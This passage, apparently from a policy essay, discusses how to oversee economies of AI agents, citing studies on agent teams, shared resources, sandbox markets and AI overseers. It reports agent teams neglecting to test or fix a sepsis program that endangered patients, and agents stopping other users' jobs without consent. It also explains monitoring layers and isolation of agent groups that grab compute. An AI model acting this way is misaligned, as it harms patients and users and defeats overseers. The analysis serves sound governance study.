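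This last condition could take months to meet, since investigators of the flash crash needed three months just to collect the stock market data. A market that hospitals or food shops relied on could not stay closed that long. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, so that a service can shut out the agents and keep serving people, but this helps only while there are still people who can place the orders.

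Stopping one agent may not be enough either, because it may have passed parts of its task to other agents. An overseer would have to track all these tasks to stop them. Some actions could be reversed afterwards, as banks already reverse fraudulent payments. But Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals may lead developers and users to supervise their agents less carefully, and no reversal can undo a physical injury.

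Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes. If the twenty companies moved their orders gradually over a year, they might not set off any alarm, and by the end of that year other suppliers could have gone out of business.

### Someone who answers for the result

In a group, each member can assume that someone else is looking after the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave this way. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and all the agents were Claude models.

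In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but missing a case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and meeting the cost limit.

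One study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for two others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A company that tests a model alone, or tests a team on one task, therefore can't predict how safely a team will perform a different task.

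In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program or notice that it endangered patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to fix the problem. Once the researchers took these three behaviors into account, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task.

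In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. Group chats, mutual review, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help.

These agents all worked towards the same goals, while agents in a market usually serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a limited resource. Across 77 scenarios, they compared this with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

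| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% of the best possible result | 64% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible result | 92% | Knowing which changes mattered most |
| A clinic's full calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions |
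| Group orders and bookings | Honored a user's request about half as often as the coordinator | – | Having to read messages before paying |

When agents shared a computing budget, they left more to others in larger groups. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and those runs usually had higher total scores. A regulator that looked only at the joint result would miss this interference.

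Having a leader did not always help. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that made the payment, but often too late for it to take the request into account. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, putting a leader in charge of payment worked about as well as trying again (47% versus 46%). Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages worked in 73% of cases.

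Independent companies have no shared manager to appoint a leader. They could all accept one AI as coordinator, but it would then decide for everyone, and any slant in its decisions would affect them all. The leaders in these experiments were AI agents, which can't answer to a court, so a person or public body would have to.

The law could hold the group itself responsible. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a coordinated system of agents as one accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation. This might work for a team like the one that built the sepsis program, but it wouldn't fit the twenty buyers, who never coordinated. In their case, the company that supplies the model is best placed to notice and correct the change, so the law could hold that company responsible.

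### People who can refuse, or do the work themselves

Chan and colleagues propose "oversight layers", which flag risky actions and let a person reject them. Reviewers may ignore flags that come too often, as with Citigroup's warnings. They also need protection when they reject an action. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives such protection to people who override a platform's software.

Refusal is of little use if the institution can't function without its AI. When Luna was offline, the employee at Andon Market couldn't even sell two mugs. A firm or agency could prepare by switching its system off for a day every few months and having staff do the essential work. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases a day and one person can handle 50. Replacing it completely would take 200 people, but if only 5% of the cases are urgent, ten people could handle those.

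Those ten people are expensive, because on most days the institution doesn't need them for these cases. They would also have to decide some real cases every week to keep their skills. A finance director could reasonably question this expense when the software rarely fails. One answer is that a board can't credibly threaten to switch off a system it can't do without. Trained staff also preserve some of the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since the institution still needs their cooperation.

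### Markets built for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing new markets for AI agents, as well as adding oversight to existing institutions. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets where agents trade with each other inside a boundary. The main design choice is how much can cross that boundary. If nothing could, a crash inside would not hurt anyone outside, but the market would be useless. If everything could, the agents would be taking part in the ordinary economy, which is where Tomašev and colleagues think things are heading. As a compromise, agents could trade in their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money.

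To enter such a market, a purchasing agent would need an ID linked to its legal owner. Before placing an order, it could ask a seller's agent for digital credentials, such as a signed statement from a marketplace that the seller has completed past orders. The buyer could check the signature, but would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace. An agent that behaved badly could lose its credentials and therefore its access to the market.

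Agents that take on important tasks would also deposit a stake and lose it if an independent overseer found them negligent or malicious. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, the overseer catches cheating one time in five, and the agent keeps the $1,000 even when caught. The stake would have to be more than $5,000 for cheating to lose money on average. This requirement would exclude small firms that can't afford the deposit.

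Stakes deter only what an overseer can recognize as misconduct. None of the twenty buyers broke a rule, so none would lose a stake. A tax may work better in that case. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charging agents for harm they cause others, for example when they fill a shared database with repetitive text that makes it harder to search. A market could charge extra for orders that push a supplier's share above 10%, but that would also penalize a supplier that grew because its packaging was better.

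Other limits would restrict what groups of agents can do together. The paper argues that general intelligence could first emerge from many specialized agents working together, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. It therefore proposes barriers between parts of the market, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that controls data. If a group took over a large share of computing power or created new agents very quickly, the market would isolate it and restrict its resources. These limits would apply whether the agents were pursuing their owner's goal or one of their own.

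Fairness is harder to build in. People with better agents tend to get better deals, so *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user's agents the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, while noting that better agents might still bid more cleverly. The paper recommends supervised trials on small problems first, such as managing a university campus's energy grid. These would show whether the rules work when agents try to get around them, but not whether companies would accept the rules if they could trade more cheaply elsewhere.

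### Competition punishes careful firms

All six requirements take money or time. A retailer that keeps 3% of its sales as profit can't spend 4% of sales on checks its rivals skip. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so the safer agents may lose business. It suggests that customers may pay more for agents with a safety certificate. This could work where the customer bears the risk, as a hospital does when it buys a diagnostic system. The packaging buyers would have little reason to pay more, since most of the harm would fall on other suppliers.

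The alternative is to make every competitor follow the same rules. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps", because competitors have more incentive to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. Countries face the same problem. If the countries that keep people in charge grow more slowly, the most powerful economies may eventually be those where people have the least influence. The cheapest measures, such as monthly totals and a named person who answers for results, therefore have the best chance of lasting.

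### Overseers that depend on AI

People can't review millions of transactions themselves. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of oversight. AI overseers would monitor the market and flag anything unusual, automated systems would freeze suspicious transactions and collect evidence, and people would decide only the hardest cases. People would depend on AI to find those cases.

Several AI overseers may not be much better than one, because different models often make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites research on more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The correlation between errors was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which people would probably choose as overseers,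 and using models from different companies did not remove it.

The institute recommends combining AI checks with human review and fixed rules. People should also examine a random sample of the cases the AI did not flag, because otherwise they would never learn what it misses. In a market with ten million transactions a month, sampling one case in a thousand would require people to review 10,000 a month. A sample this size would reveal common errors but could easily miss a rare one, or a bias too slight to show in any single case.

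### Complete records and surveillance

A record of everything a person's agent does is also a record of much of that person's life. If the agent books doctors, donates to a political party and searches for a lawyer, anyone who can read the record knows all of this. Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that can predict and prevent unrest, and complete records of what agents do would help them do so. Regulators who required such records to protect people's influence over companies would then weaken people's influence over the state.

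Some of this conflict has a technical solution. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, or that it acts for a resident of a town without disclosing which one. An independent intermediary could hold the names behind agent IDs and release them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. None of this protects people from a government that can change the conditions, so the safest option is not to create a record at all. Monthly totals from companies are less intrusive than a permanent record of every agent's actions.

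### Which regulator would act?

The twenty packaging buyers might include a bank, a hospital and a supermarket, each with its own regulator. A competition authority covers all three, but it mainly looks for agreements between firms, abuse of a dominant position and harmful mergers. It would have little reason to act against a supplier that has 15% of the market and has done nothing wrong. Two agencies had to investigate the flash crash jointly, even though it took place within one industry.

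Recent laws also focus on individual decisions. The Platform Work Directive and California's No Robo Bosses Act protect a worker from a particular automated decision, and neither would apply to the buyers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could be part of this duty, which would give regulators a starting point for studying groups.

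Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, helps agents from different companies communicate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. These technical standards make it easier for agents to work together, but they don't specify who should measure the results or be responsible for them. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making it illegal to do business with unregistered agents, but a government could enforce such a law only within its own borders, and agents can trade across them.

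A new regulator covering every sector would be slow to set up and would hold a great deal of sensitive data. A smaller step would be a joint office that receives aggregate figures from existing regulators, looks for changes that cross sectors and reports them to whichever agency can act. It could have spotted the packaging supplier's rise within a month or two. Some agency would still need the power to act on a change that broke no law.
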